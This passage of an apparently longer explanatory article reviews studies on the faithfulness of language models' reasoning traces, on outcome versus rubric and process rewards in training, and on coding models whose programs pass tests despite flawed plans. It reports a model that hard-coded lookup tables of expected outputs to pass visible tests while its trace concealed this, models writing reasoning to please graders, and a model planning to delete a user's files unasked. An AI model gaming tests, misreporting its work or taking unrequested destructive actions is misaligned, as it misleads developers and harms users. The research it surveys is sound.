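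Models trained without traces solved 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for models trained on correct traces and 83.3% for models trained on swapped traces. On a second, cave-like type of maze, models trained on correct traces solved 56.2%, and those trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, so a model doesn't need to write one to find a correct path. But the checker rejects a whole trace for a single illegal move, so a rejected trace could still contain something that helps the model.

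Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes produced a correct path after an invalid trace. Of the correct paths, 2.3% followed an invalid trace on the first type of maze and 18.9% did on the cave-like type. In a separate test on problems longer than those in training, the share rose to almost half.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same group, reports more mixed results. The researchers again trained models from scratch, this time on artificial arithmetic word problems with up to 15 operations. The problems involve quantities that depend on one another, such as the number of organs per manatee.

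| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 27.8% |

The 81.7% in the second row comes mostly from short problems. At 15 operations, the model trained on swapped traces did little better than always answering zero, which would score about 15%. Light shuffling didn't lower accuracy, even though none of that model's traces passed the checker. Heavier shuffling lowered it a lot on the longest problems. So, unlike in the mazes, the content of the traces mattered here once the problems were long enough.

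On the hardest problems, the model trained on correct traces gave an invalid trace with 31.6% of its correct answers. More than half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Sometimes a wrong quantity has the same value as the right one, as when a program reads the wrong variable but both variables hold 21. Such a trace looks right line by line unless the reader also checks where each number comes from.

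Training on wrong traces can also help larger models, including with code. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on traces from stronger models that all ended in a wrong answer. This could still improve their results in mathematics and on the programming benchmark MBPP. But a trace with a wrong answer usually contains many correct steps, so this is much weaker evidence than the maze result that the content of traces is unimportant.

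### The dispute over what traces mean

Kambhampati accepts that traces improve a model's answers, but not that they describe how the model found those answers. His working hypothesis is that a model performs "approximate retrieval" from its training data, something between pattern matching and reasoning. In his view, the trace adds words that make a good answer easier to retrieve, much as a person might mumble to jog their memory. He told Quanta Magazine that describing each step before giving the solution would be much harder for a language model than guessing the solution.

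Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that describing the raw text a model writes before its answer as "thinking" gives users false confidence. They exclude summaries written afterwards, and also tool calls, which must have a meaning outside the model to work.

OpenAI's Bubeck takes nearly the opposite view and says that his company's model reasons "like a human would". In 2025, Apple published a study that found reasoning models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Bubeck blames this on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Even if he is right about Apple's results, his reply doesn't address the mazes or the arithmetic problems, where the models often succeeded and the question was whether their traces were valid.

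A similar objection applies to those experiments, though, because the models had between 124 million and 380 million parameters and learned a single artificial task. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely consistent results from further training of Qwen3 8B, but that is still a small model. Outsiders can't repeat the tests on the strongest commercial models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their raw chains of thought. Bubeck invited readers to look at the chain behind OpenAI's solution to a famous geometry problem, but the company had released only a rewritten summary.

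The experiments on larger models don't fully support either side. Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading an "aha" in a trace as a sign of sudden insight. But Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and "aha" moments occur almost only in responses where the probes show a large change in the model's expected answer. This suggests that such phrases reflect real uncertainty, at least roughly, although they could not consistently show that the two happen at the same moment. Kambhampati's account can accommodate much of this evidence because it allows for related words to help, but that flexibility also makes it hard to test. The stronger claim that the content of a trace never matters is wrong, given how shuffling affected the longer arithmetic problems.

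### A trace as an account of the code

A coding trace often contains a draft of the program. On one HumanEval Pro problem, Qwen3-32B wrote 7,430 tokens of reasoning before a 12-line answer, and the reasoning already contained the complete function. When the final program repeats a draft like this, it very probably came from the draft.

We have much less reason to trust a trace's explanation of why the program looks as it does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a small model, Gemma3-4B, that was rewarded in training for passing tests it could see. The model often wrote a lookup table of the expected outputs instead of solving the task, while its trace contained only generic talk about debugging. Someone who read only the trace would miss the lookup table, which is plainly visible in the code.

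A developer can therefore use a trace as a draft and as a source of claims to check. If the trace includes the claim that a list is never empty, the developer can look for a caller that passes an empty one. A passage that appears to check an edge case may not have affected the program. A misleading comment may have influenced the program even if it doesn't appear in the trace.

With an open model, a developer can also test whether the answer depends on a particular claim in the trace. Suppose the trace says the input is sorted, and the program uses binary search, which works only on sorted data. The developer can change "sorted" to "unsorted", remove any later text that depends on it, and have the model write the program several times from each version. If it uses binary search equally often in both cases, the claim probably didn't determine the method. Huang and colleagues shortened their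 traces but did not alter single claims, so it is unknown how often changing a coding model's stated reasons would change its code. Developers can't run this test on most commercial models, because the visible reasoning is at best a summary of text that the company keeps private.

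## Training that rewards only the final answer

Flawed reasoning can persist in a model because of how its developers trained it. Models gain much of their skill in mathematics and programming from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual version, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A process reward scores the written steps, instead of the answer or in addition to it. Most developers use outcome rewards because answers are easy to check reliably, but these rewards give a lucky solution the same score as a sound one.

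### Two solutions with the same score

Suppose a model makes four attempts to simplify 16/64. The first divides both numbers by 16 and gets 1/4. The second crosses out the 6 in each number and also gets 1/4, which Mang and colleagues use as an example of numerical coincidence. The other two give wrong answers.

GRPO, a common training method, calculates each attempt's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the attempt's score and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Here the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Training raises the probability of the text in both right attempts with equal weight, including the crossing out.

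The same happens when unit tests score a program. This one is meant to check whether a whole number is a perfect square:

```
def is_square(n):
    return math.isqrt(n) ** 2 == n
```

A perfect-square checker that passes its input straight to `math.isqrt` crashes on negative numbers, because the function doesn't accept them. If the tests try only 15 and 16, this program gets the same score as one that handles negative numbers correctly. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a model trained only on test results whose program for a perfect-square task didn't handle negative numbers. The program passed the basic tests but failed a stricter set. A model can also write a correct program after describing the code incorrectly in its reasoning, and unit tests can't detect this because they check only the program.

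### Why sound reasoning can still gain ground

Crossing out the shared digit correctly reduces 16/64 to 1/4, but it also turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2. Over many fractions, proper division gives the right answer far more often. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, GRPO favours sound reasoning on average.

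The earlier formula for the flawed share used s for the chance of a sound derivation and g for the chance that a flawed one reaches the right answer. If sound derivations always succeed, the average score is m = s + (1 − s)g, with a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). The average advantages are then:

sound: (1 − m) / √(m(1 − m))

flawed: (g − m) / √(m(1 − m))

| s | g | Average score | Sound derivations | Flawed derivations |
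|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.41 | +1.19 | −0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.65 | −0.44 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | +0.10 | −0.10 |

In the second row, a lucky solution gets +0.65, the same as a sound one. Flawed derivations average −0.44 only because half of them give wrong answers and get −1.53. An outcome reward therefore discourages flawed reasoning only to the extent that the reasoning leads to wrong answers.

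This pressure weakens when answers are easy to guess or recall, as in the third row. With eight attempts per problem, all eight are right 92% of the time. When that happens, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Training on small groups can reinforce flawed reasoning when problems are hard. Suppose s is 0.02 and g is 0.05. In about two thirds of groups of eight with at least one right answer, every right answer comes from flawed reasoning, so training on those groups reinforces only flawed reasoning. The average over very many groups still favours sound reasoning, but a training run may use each problem only a few times.

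Weak tests are worse because more attempts don't help. If no test uses a negative number, a program whose only fault is ignoring negative numbers always passes. For that flaw, g is 1, so the difference in advantage disappears.

The theorem's last step, which concludes that sound reasoning becomes steadily more common, also has a gap. A model can attempt a sound derivation but can't guarantee one. Suppose careful attempts succeed 60% of the time and recalling an answer succeeds 80% of the time. Each successful derivation gets a positive advantage, but careful attempts score below average overall. If training can change only how often the model makes careful attempts, it will make them rarer, and sound derivations will become rarer too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training may sometimes reinforce a wrong habit that happens to give right answers.

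### The dispute over CoT-Pass@K

Wen and colleagues were responding to a 2025 study by Yue and colleagues, which found that models trained with outcome rewards beat the same models without that training on a single attempt, but often fall behind them when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had.

Wen and colleagues objected that Pass@K, which needs only one right answer in K attempts, also counts lucky answers. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, requires at least one attempt with both a right answer and sound reasoning. Suppose a model attempts a problem 64 times and gets 8 right answers, 2 of them with sound reasoning. Pass@8, the chance that 8 attempts drawn at random from these 64 include a right answer, is 68%, while CoT-Pass@8 is 24%.

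One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with outcome rewards, and used a smaller DeepSeek model to judge each solution's reasoning several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, the trained model scored clearly higher on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third that includes many physics problems.

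They also repeated the training themselves and found that the share of right answers with sound reasoning rose from the first steps. After 180 steps, the model got most of the easier training questions right nearly every time, but a substantial part of its right answers still had flawed reasoning. This may be because training puts little pressure on the model to improve its reasoning once nearly every attempt succeeds (see the third row of the table).

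The judge is the weak point of this evidence. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested the metric by planting errors in solutions. Errors in the reasoning barely changed how often any of the judges accepted it, because they mostly checked whether the reasoning and the answer agreed. The metric's original judge also accepted most wrong answers. In another test, a larger token budget raised Pass@64 by more than 50 points, and CoT-Pass@64 equaled it throughout, so checking the reasoning made no difference to the score.

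Still, the judge rejected many of the untrained model's AIME solutions, and Wen and colleagues confirmed flaws by hand in many cases. The judge may also have favoured the trained model because its reasoning fits its answers better. Outcome training probably improved the reasoning on these problems, but CoT-Pass@K is a poor measure of how much.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) needs no judge because it counts a problem as solved only if a set proportion of attempts are right. This removes most lucky guesses, but a flawed method that works reliably would still count. Luck may matter less than Wen and colleagues suppose. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports a manual check of a random sample of outputs, which found valid reasoning behind most right answers.

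It remains unclear how deeply training that rewards only the final answer changes a model's reasoning. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists evidence that this training changes only 1–4% of tokens, but also evidence that it helps models solve problems they previously could not. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that the training changes a model's output without reshaping how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

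### Training that makes the reasoning less important

Even sound reasoning is of limited use to a reader if the answer doesn't depend on it. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle. They measured dependence by cutting the reasoning short at each token and checking how much the probability of the final answer changed. They measured sufficiency by removing the answer from the reasoning and checking whether a second model gave the same answer with and without seeing the question.

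Dependence fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer without reasoning did about as well as one trained with it. On the other tasks, training with reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. Outcome rewards therefore seem to preserve useful reasoning mainly on tasks the model cannot solve without it.

First training the model on 64 worked examples from a stronger model substantially raised both measures on eight tasks with low scores. Adding either measure to the reward improved both measures without lowering accuracy. Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is sound, though, because an answer can depend on a wrong step, and a second model can follow that step to the same answer.

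### The rubric-reward experiment

Mang and colleagues rewarded the quality of the reasoning directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each training problem. For their sample problem, proving that four given points form a square, the rubric could give 1 point for stating which properties will prove this, 6 for calculating and verifying them, and 3 for drawing the conclusion. Showing only that the four sides are equal doesn't earn full marks, because the shape could be a rhombus that isn't a square. The rubric has to suit any valid method, so it gives points for the necessary parts of an argument without prescribing each line.

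Gemini scored sample solutions against these rubrics, and Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to reproduce the scores. They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on about 9,000 problems, with eight attempts per problem. The baseline copy received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other copy was rewarded by rubric score, so 7 points out of 10 gave a reward of 0.7. All other settings were the same.

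The rubric-trained model did better on all four test benchmarks. The table shows the results on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts at each problem. The first row is calculated from the published figures, and Gemini checked the working for the second.

| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| At least one right answer | 57.9% | 83.9% |
| At least one right answer with sound working | 26.7% | 62.6% |

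The mix of flaws changed too. Miracle steps, where the right result appears with no valid derivation, fell 71%, from 175 to 50. Neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, and unverified assumptions from 213 to 167. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, an increase Mang and colleagues attribute to longer, more detailed solutions.

These counts leave out every flawed solution that Gemini had given full marks, on the grounds that a rubric reward could not have corrected it. The rubric-trained model was trained to get full marks, so the counts probably leave out more of its flawed solutions, and the 71% may be too high.

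Human judges found a smaller improvement. They judged the reasoning flawed in 33% of the rubric-trained model's right answers (153 of 457), compared with 38% of the baseline's (152 of 403), and a difference this small could be chance. The number of flawed solutions didn't fall, but sound ones rose from 251 to 304. This fits the large gain on the AIME, where one sound solution in 1,024 attempts is enough.

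It is also unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding the reasoning. The rubrics contained information from Gemini, a much stronger model, about what a good solution needs, while the baseline learned only from right answers. Mang and colleagues say they can't fully separate the two effects.

### Rewarding the reasoning behind code

Fan and colleagues applied a process reward to code generation. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model write reasoning for programming problems, then produce both improved and deliberately flawed versions of it. They trained a 7-billion-parameter grader on these to prefer the better reasoning. They then used the grader to train Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, rewarding the reasoning behind a program only if the program passed all the tests.

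| Training | Average score on four code benchmarks |
|---|---|
| No further training | 50.4% |
| Reward for passing tests | 54.9% |
| Reward for passing tests and for reasoning | 58.5% |

The reasoning score also helps when every attempt passes, because the model can still learn from differences in that score when the test results are all the same. Fan and colleagues measured whether the programs worked but didn't count how many working programs had flawed explanations behind them, so that share could have risen or fallen.

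### Steps written for the grader

A process reward depends on the accuracy of its grader. Fan and colleagues tested theirs on 219 pairs of better and worse reasoning, which two people had checked by hand. It picked the better one 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Of the solutions that Mang and colleagues' grader gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed, so training gave those the highest possible reward.

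Graders also overlook gaps in reasoning. *C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) tested three frontier models as judges of reasoning, and all three gave high marks for completeness even when substantial parts of the argument were missing.

During training, the model can learn to exploit such weaknesses. When Fan and colleagues gave the reasoning reward whether or not the program worked, the average reasoning score rose almost to its maximum within 50 steps, while the programs stopped improving. Requiring the program to pass prevented this rapid rise. But that requirement protects the program more than the reasoning, because among programs that pass, the model can still increase its reward by writing whatever reasoning the grader scores highly.

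A process reward computed by a simple formula can also go wrong. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on school word problems. Their process reward was the share of written steps whose results matched a reference solution, with a penalty for excessive length.

| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning, on 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
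| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% |

Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that process rewards produced more valid steps, but in their results, process-only training had the lowest validity and often led to long, self-contradictory solutions. The reward counted matching steps one by one, so a solution could score well even if its steps didn't fit together. Validity was much higher when a small outcome reward was added, though 45 questions are too few to measure the effect precisely.

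*Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) points out that graders need costly training data and that a fixed grader often falls behind as the model's reasoning changes.

For code, running the program can replace some of the grader's judgment. *The Imitation Game* (2026) turns competition programs into reasoning problems and rewards a model for each checkpoint of the program's run that its reasoning reaches, such as reading the input or completing a step of the algorithm. Because the checkpoints come from a program, they are harder to satisfy with plausible wording. But they follow one intended solution, so a model that solves the problem in another valid way might lose points.

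## Generated code, bug finding and repair

Most of what developers ask of a model has no single right answer, unlike predicting a program's output or solving a competition problem. Many different programs can meet the same request, and a test suite checks each of them on only a few inputs. In debugging, developers also need a correct explanation, because it determines which line they change and where else they look.

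### Flawed chains behind passing programs

In *Are They All Good?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often working code follows a flawed chain of thought. They tested three reasoning models from December 2024 and January 2025. Each model wrote 230 Python functions from CoderEval, a benchmark based on open-source projects, and 111 new features from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from GitHub projects. This produced 1,023 programs, each with a chain of thought. Of the 210 programs that passed their tests, 25 (11.9%) had a flawed chain.

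| Model | Programs that passed | Flawed chain | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 62 | 18 | 29% |
| OpenAI o1 | 71 | 7 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77 | 0 | 0% |

All 25 cases come from CoderEval. Only 15 of the 333 attempts at new features passed, too few to conclude much about larger tasks. With 77 programs, DeepSeek-R1's true share could still be as high as about 5%.

The labels may also make the share look lower than it is. The people who labelled the failures could see the error messages and a reference solution, and it is easier to find fault with a plan when you know that the code failed. On CoderEval, DeepSeek-R1's labels match the test results perfectly, with all 70 chains behind passing code labelled correct and all 160 behind failing code labelled incorrect. At least some of the 160 failures probably followed a sound plan, especially as Zhang and colleagues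 blame about 60% of this model's faulty chains on prompts that were unclear or left out necessary information. If knowing the test results made the labellers stricter with failing code, it may also have made them more lenient with passing code.

### How a program can pass after a wrong plan

One of the CoderEval tasks is to write a function that saves a configuration file. It must create any missing folders, and it must stop if the file already exists and the caller has not allowed overwriting. A model's plan covered everything except the folders, and its program followed the plan:

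```
def write_configuration(config_filename, rendered_config,
                        mode=0o600, overwrite=False):
    if os.path.exists(config_filename) and not overwrite:
        return
    with open(config_filename, 'w') as f:
        f.write(rendered_config)
    os.chmod(config_filename, mode)
```

This program crashes if the folder doesn't exist. Zhang and colleagues use it as an example of a failure, but it could easily have passed.

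The model might have added a line to create the folder even though its plan left that step out. Programs that write files often contain such a line, so a model trained on many of them could add it regardless of the plan. Zhang and colleagues explain their 25 cases in roughly this way, suggesting that the model's general knowledge and understanding of the context correct a wrong step while it writes the code.

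Alternatively, the tests might have written only to folders that already existed. The program would then have passed with the bug still in it.

A developer should treat these two cases very differently. In the first, the code is correct but the plan misdescribes it. In the second, the plan accurately describes faulty code, so a careful reader could find the bug by noticing the missing step. The 11.9% figure doesn't distinguish between them, so some of the 25 programs may be incorrect.

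A grading prompt used by Fan and colleagues would help here. A model given this prompt judges whether the reasoning has a flaw and whether the code follows the reasoning. It answers "Yes" if the code follows flawed reasoning, "No" if the code follows sound reasoning, and puts any program that departs from its reasoning in a third category. Grading the 25 programs this way would show which ones probably contain the same flaw as their plan. The third category would need a second check because it mixes sound and flawed plans.

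### Sound plans followed by failing code

The opposite mismatch is more common in the same data. The published counts imply that 56 of the 241 correct chains, or 23.2%, led to code that failed its tests. The abstract gives 18.5%, and so does the abstract of the journal version, *Are They All Good?* (2026), which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in June 2026. The counts add up to the stated totals, so 23.2% seems the better figure. (Both abstracts also describe all 1,023 programs as failures, although 210 passed.)

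Each figure combines two benchmarks with very different results. On CoderEval, 12 of 182 correct chains (7%) led to failing code, compared with 44 of 59 (75%) for the new features. A new feature often needs matching changes in several files, and the code can have an error in one of them even when the whole plan is correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to models not following their own plans.

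Some of these labels are debatable too. In one task, a function has to tidy a list of file paths. If a path ends in a separator, such as the slash in `c/`, "the pathname separator character is removed". The model planned to remove the trailing separator, but its code used `rstrip`, which removes every separator at the end. For `c//` the code returns `c`, while the tests apparently expect `c/`. Zhang and colleagues attribute the error to an unclear prompt. But the prompt mentions a single character and the plan agrees with it, so the mistake seems to appear first in the code. Another reader could reasonably have labelled this a sound plan followed by a faulty program.

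Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, also found that most failures didn't involve an obvious logical error. They recruited 21 people to read the chains that six reasoning models wrote for 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that requires programs to combine several Python libraries. The readers found logic problems in 7.5% of the 600 chains. They found gaps in 44.5%, most often because the chain ignored unusual inputs.

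Based on the published pass rates, 219 of the 600 programs passed and 381 failed. About 45 chains had a logic problem. Even if all 45 belonged to failing programs, 336 of the failures (88%) would have followed a chain that people found logically consistent. The share of passing programs whose chain had a logic problem could be anywhere from 0% to 21%, with 21% being the figure if all 45 belonged to passing programs. Xue and colleagues don't report the actual share.

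Gaps in the chain were only weakly related to failure. The correlation between completeness and failure was −0.10 on ordinary tasks and −0.22 on hard ones, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. The format of the chains may partly explain this. Xue and colleagues told every model to reason in numbered steps, and the models wrote about six per task, too few to mention many details that the program may still handle. In one example, readers marked a chain down because it never mentioned that the function should return a tuple, which a model can easily get right without saying so.

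### Correcting the plan

If a flawed plan causes faulty code, correcting the plan should help. Zhang and colleagues tried this on failures they blamed on the model's own reasoning. They told the model only that its steps had quality issues in one version, and exactly what was wrong in another.

The published success rates for CoderEval are low, from 1.7% to 7.4%, but they seem to be shares of all 230 functions, including those that needed no repair. If so, the general message led to about 23 repaired programs across the three models, and the detailed one to about 36. A precise diagnosis therefore helped, but just telling the model to try again produced nearly two thirds as many repairs. On the new features, even detailed feedback repaired only a few programs.

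The models also struggled to find the flaws themselves. On CoderEval, DeepSeek-R1 detected 8.75% of faulty chains and o1 detected 0.6%. When the three models debated each chain, detection rose to between 29% and 44%. These figures should be treated with caution because the precision scores published with them make little sense. Precision is the share of flagged chains that are faulty. About three quarters of the CoderEval chains were faulty, so a model that flagged chains at random would score about 74%, yet the best score on that benchmark is 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues must have calculated something other than ordinary precision.

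### What passing the tests shows

A correct program has to work on every valid input, and no test suite covers them all. If a program gives a wrong result on 1% of inputs, twenty randomly chosen tests would all pass 82% of the time. Developers choose tests deliberately, but that only helps with the cases they think of.

Tests can also miss unwanted side effects. One BigCodeBench task asks for a function that copies certain files into a zip archive. In Xue and colleagues' study, a model planned to delete the original files afterwards "to keep the source clean", which nobody had asked for. The program would pass a test that only checked the archive, but the user would lose the files. Another task asks for a count plus a random number generated from a given seed. The model planned a special case for seed 2 to match the example in the prompt. If the tests use the same example, the program could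 pass even if its general method were wrong.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined how often this happens with repairs to real software. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues that OpenAI had people screen for quality. Three automated tools had produced 877 plausible patches for these issues, meaning patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Wang and colleagues checked the patches in three stages.

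SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. Wang and colleagues also ran the project's other tests, and 68 patches (7.8%) failed. One of them changed how a web framework encodes session data, so the framework's existing decoder could no longer read the result.

They then had a language model write new tests that would pass with the developers' patch and fail with the generated one, or the reverse. Such a test shows that the two patches behave differently. The model wrote such a test for 260 patches (29.6%).

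A difference doesn't prove that the generated patch is wrong, since the issue may allow both behaviours. So in the last stage, Wang and colleagues examined 77 of the 260 by hand:

| Verdict | Patches |
|---|---|
| Incorrect | 22 |
| Correct | 4 |
| Impossible to decide from the issue and the code | 51 |

Eleven of the 22 incorrect patches fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Six fixed the problem only for some inputs. The other five either made unnecessary changes that caused a fault or contained a plain mistake, such as using a name the program never defines.

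From these results, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11.0% of plausible patches are incorrect. With a sample of 77, the figure could plausibly be from about 8% to 14%. The estimate also counts every undecided patch as correct, and if all 51 were incorrect, it would be about 31%. Some faults probably escaped all three stages, because the tests came from GPT-4o mini, a small model even at the time.

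The study is from March 2025, so it doesn't show how often current tools produce incorrect patches. But the gaps it found in the tests don't depend on the tool, so a newer tool's incorrect patches can pass too. The gaps can also distort comparisons between tools. LearnByInteract solved 60.2% of the issues and OpenHands 53.0%, but excluding patches that behaved differently from the developers' own reduced the lead from 7.2 points to 2.2.

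### When tests reject good code

Tests can also reject correct patches. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified partly because some tests in the original benchmark were too specific or unrelated to the issue, so a patch could solve the problem and still fail. When Wang and colleagues ran the projects' full test suites, they had to exclude coding-style checks, such as one for spaces at the end of a line, because these would have rejected working patches.

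Other tests require information that isn't in the prompt. One CoderEval function has to return a particular optional module written in C, but the prompt doesn't name the module. The model wrote a placeholder with a comment telling the user to replace it, and the program failed. The model could not have worked out the name even with sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues still count the chain as faulty, although they attribute the fault to the prompt.

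Of the 44 new features that failed after a sound plan, some may have had programs that met the request in a way the tests didn't allow, but it's impossible to tell how many from the test results alone.

### A patch that removes the error message

A patch can make an error disappear without fixing its cause. One of the clearest examples in Wang and colleagues' study concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) caused the error "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted", although neither coordinate is imaginary. The error occurred only when the user turned off evaluation, which makes SymPy leave expressions as written instead of simplifying them.

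The error comes from a check on every numerical coordinate `a`. SymPy raises the error if Python treats `im(a)`, the coordinate's imaginary part, as true. For a real number, the imaginary part is 0, which Python treats as false, so the check passes. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves `im(1)` as an unevaluated expression instead of reducing it to 0. Python treats that expression as true, so the check rejects every numerical point.

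CodeStory, one of the three tools, made the check run only when evaluation is on. SymPy's developers kept the check in both cases but changed the condition to `im(a).is_zero is False`, which rejects a coordinate only if its imaginary part is known not to be zero. The two patches differ in one of the three cases below, where `I` is the imaginary unit:

| Point | Evaluation | Original code | CodeStory's patch | Developers' patch |
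|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | off | rejected (wrong) | accepted | accepted |
| (I, 1) | on | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| (I, 1) | off | rejected | accepted (wrong) | rejected |

The benchmark's tests didn't include the case in the last row, so CodeStory's patch passed.

An explanation of this patch might read, "The check for imaginary coordinates fails when evaluation is off, so it now runs only when evaluation is on." This is true and identifies the right line, but it doesn't explain why the check fails. A developer who accepts this explanation unknowingly loses a safety check. They also don't learn that `im` is unreliable as a yes/no test when evaluation is off, so they have no reason to look for the same mistake elsewhere in the library.

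When a developer asks why a program fails, a wrong diagnosis is a wrong answer, even if the accompanying patch passes every test. It therefore does more damage than a wrong explanation of a correct output, because that output is still usable.

### Finding the faulty line

Before repairing a bug, a developer has to find the line that causes it, a task called fault localisation. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* (Haroon, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can still do this after someone rewrites the program without changing what it does.

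The researchers started with 1,307 Java and Python programs, each with a written description of its purpose. They inserted one simple fault into each program, such as a loop that runs once too often or a minus sign in place of a plus. They then gave ten models the faulty program and its description and asked for the faulty line. When a model found it, they edited the code in ways that didn't change its behavior, left the fault in place and asked the same model again. The experiment had 750,013 tasks. The models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

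After the mutations, the models failed to find the fault in 78% of cases. The average results by type of change were:

| Change | Faults the models still found |
|---|---|
| Misleading variable names | 29% |
| Misleading comments | 26% |
| Added code that never runs | 20% |
| Functions in a different order (Java only) | about 17% |

In one program that simulated a car, the inserted fault shifted the car's vertical position by one. After the researchers added unused code for checking sensor readings, a model blamed a line in that code. A line that never runs can't move the car, so the model failed to follow the control flow. Changing the order of the functions is also a useful test because it adds nothing false or distracting. The models were much better at finding faults near the top of a file. Of the faults they found, 56% were in the first quarter of the program and only 6% were in the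 last.

The 78% probably overstates the effect of the mutations. Haroon and colleagues' procedure doesn't include a second attempt at the unchanged program, so some of the 78% may be ordinary variation between attempts. Averaged over the published scores, the models found only about a quarter of the faults in the first place. If those successes had been pure luck, a second attempt at the same program would have failed about three quarters of the time. They weren't pure luck, because the models still found 43% of the faults after a single change to a Python program.

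The effect of adding more changes is better evidence because it compares rewritten programs with each other. As the number of changes rose from one to eight, the share of faults the models found fell from 42.9% to 29.3% in Python and from 15.8% to 8.6% in Java. These drops are much smaller than 78%, but ordinary variation is unlikely to explain them.

There is also a problem with the study's main example. The program should list every way to place n queens on an n-by-n chessboard so that no two attack each other. The inserted fault makes one of the diagonal checks stop a row too early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found this fault in the original version. After the researchers gave a function and a variable misleading names and added a false comment, it blamed a different line:

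```
result.append(list())
```

Haroon and colleagues count this as a mistake. But as printed, the line stores an empty list whenever the program finds a solution, so the user would never see where the queens go. The printed program is abridged, so the full version may differ. If it doesn't, the program had two faults and the answer key listed only one, so a reasonable answer was marked wrong.

Haroon and colleagues recorded which line each model named, but not why. The programs averaged about 250 lines, so a blind guess would almost never succeed, but a model can notice that a line looks odd without understanding the fault. A `return` in the middle of a function stands out, and seven of the ten models did best on faults of that kind. Some of the correct answers could therefore rest on flawed reasoning.

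### Testing a diagnosis

Studies of security flaws show why a model's explanation should be scored separately from its verdict. In the test by Hu and colleagues described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol missed the actual flaw in more than three quarters of the cases where it correctly judged code to be vulnerable. Scoring only the verdict would have counted all of these cases as successes. Asking for the faulty line as well would have caught some of them, but as the SymPy bug shows, a model can name the right line and still misunderstand the cause.

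A developer can often test a diagnosis by checking what else would have to be true if it were correct. If SymPy's error occurs because Python treats `im(1)` as true when evaluation is off, then `bool(im(1))` should return True in that setting, which one line of code can check. If CodeStory's patch is right, it should still reject a point with an imaginary coordinate when evaluation is off, but it does not reject the point (I, 1).

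The same approach works for the cache function in Hu and colleagues' study, where the model identified the wrong line as the cause. A developer could change only that line and run the function under a tool that detects the use of freed memory. If the tool still reports the error, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, even though the model correctly labeled the function as vulnerable.

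## Deciding when to rely on a model in critical software

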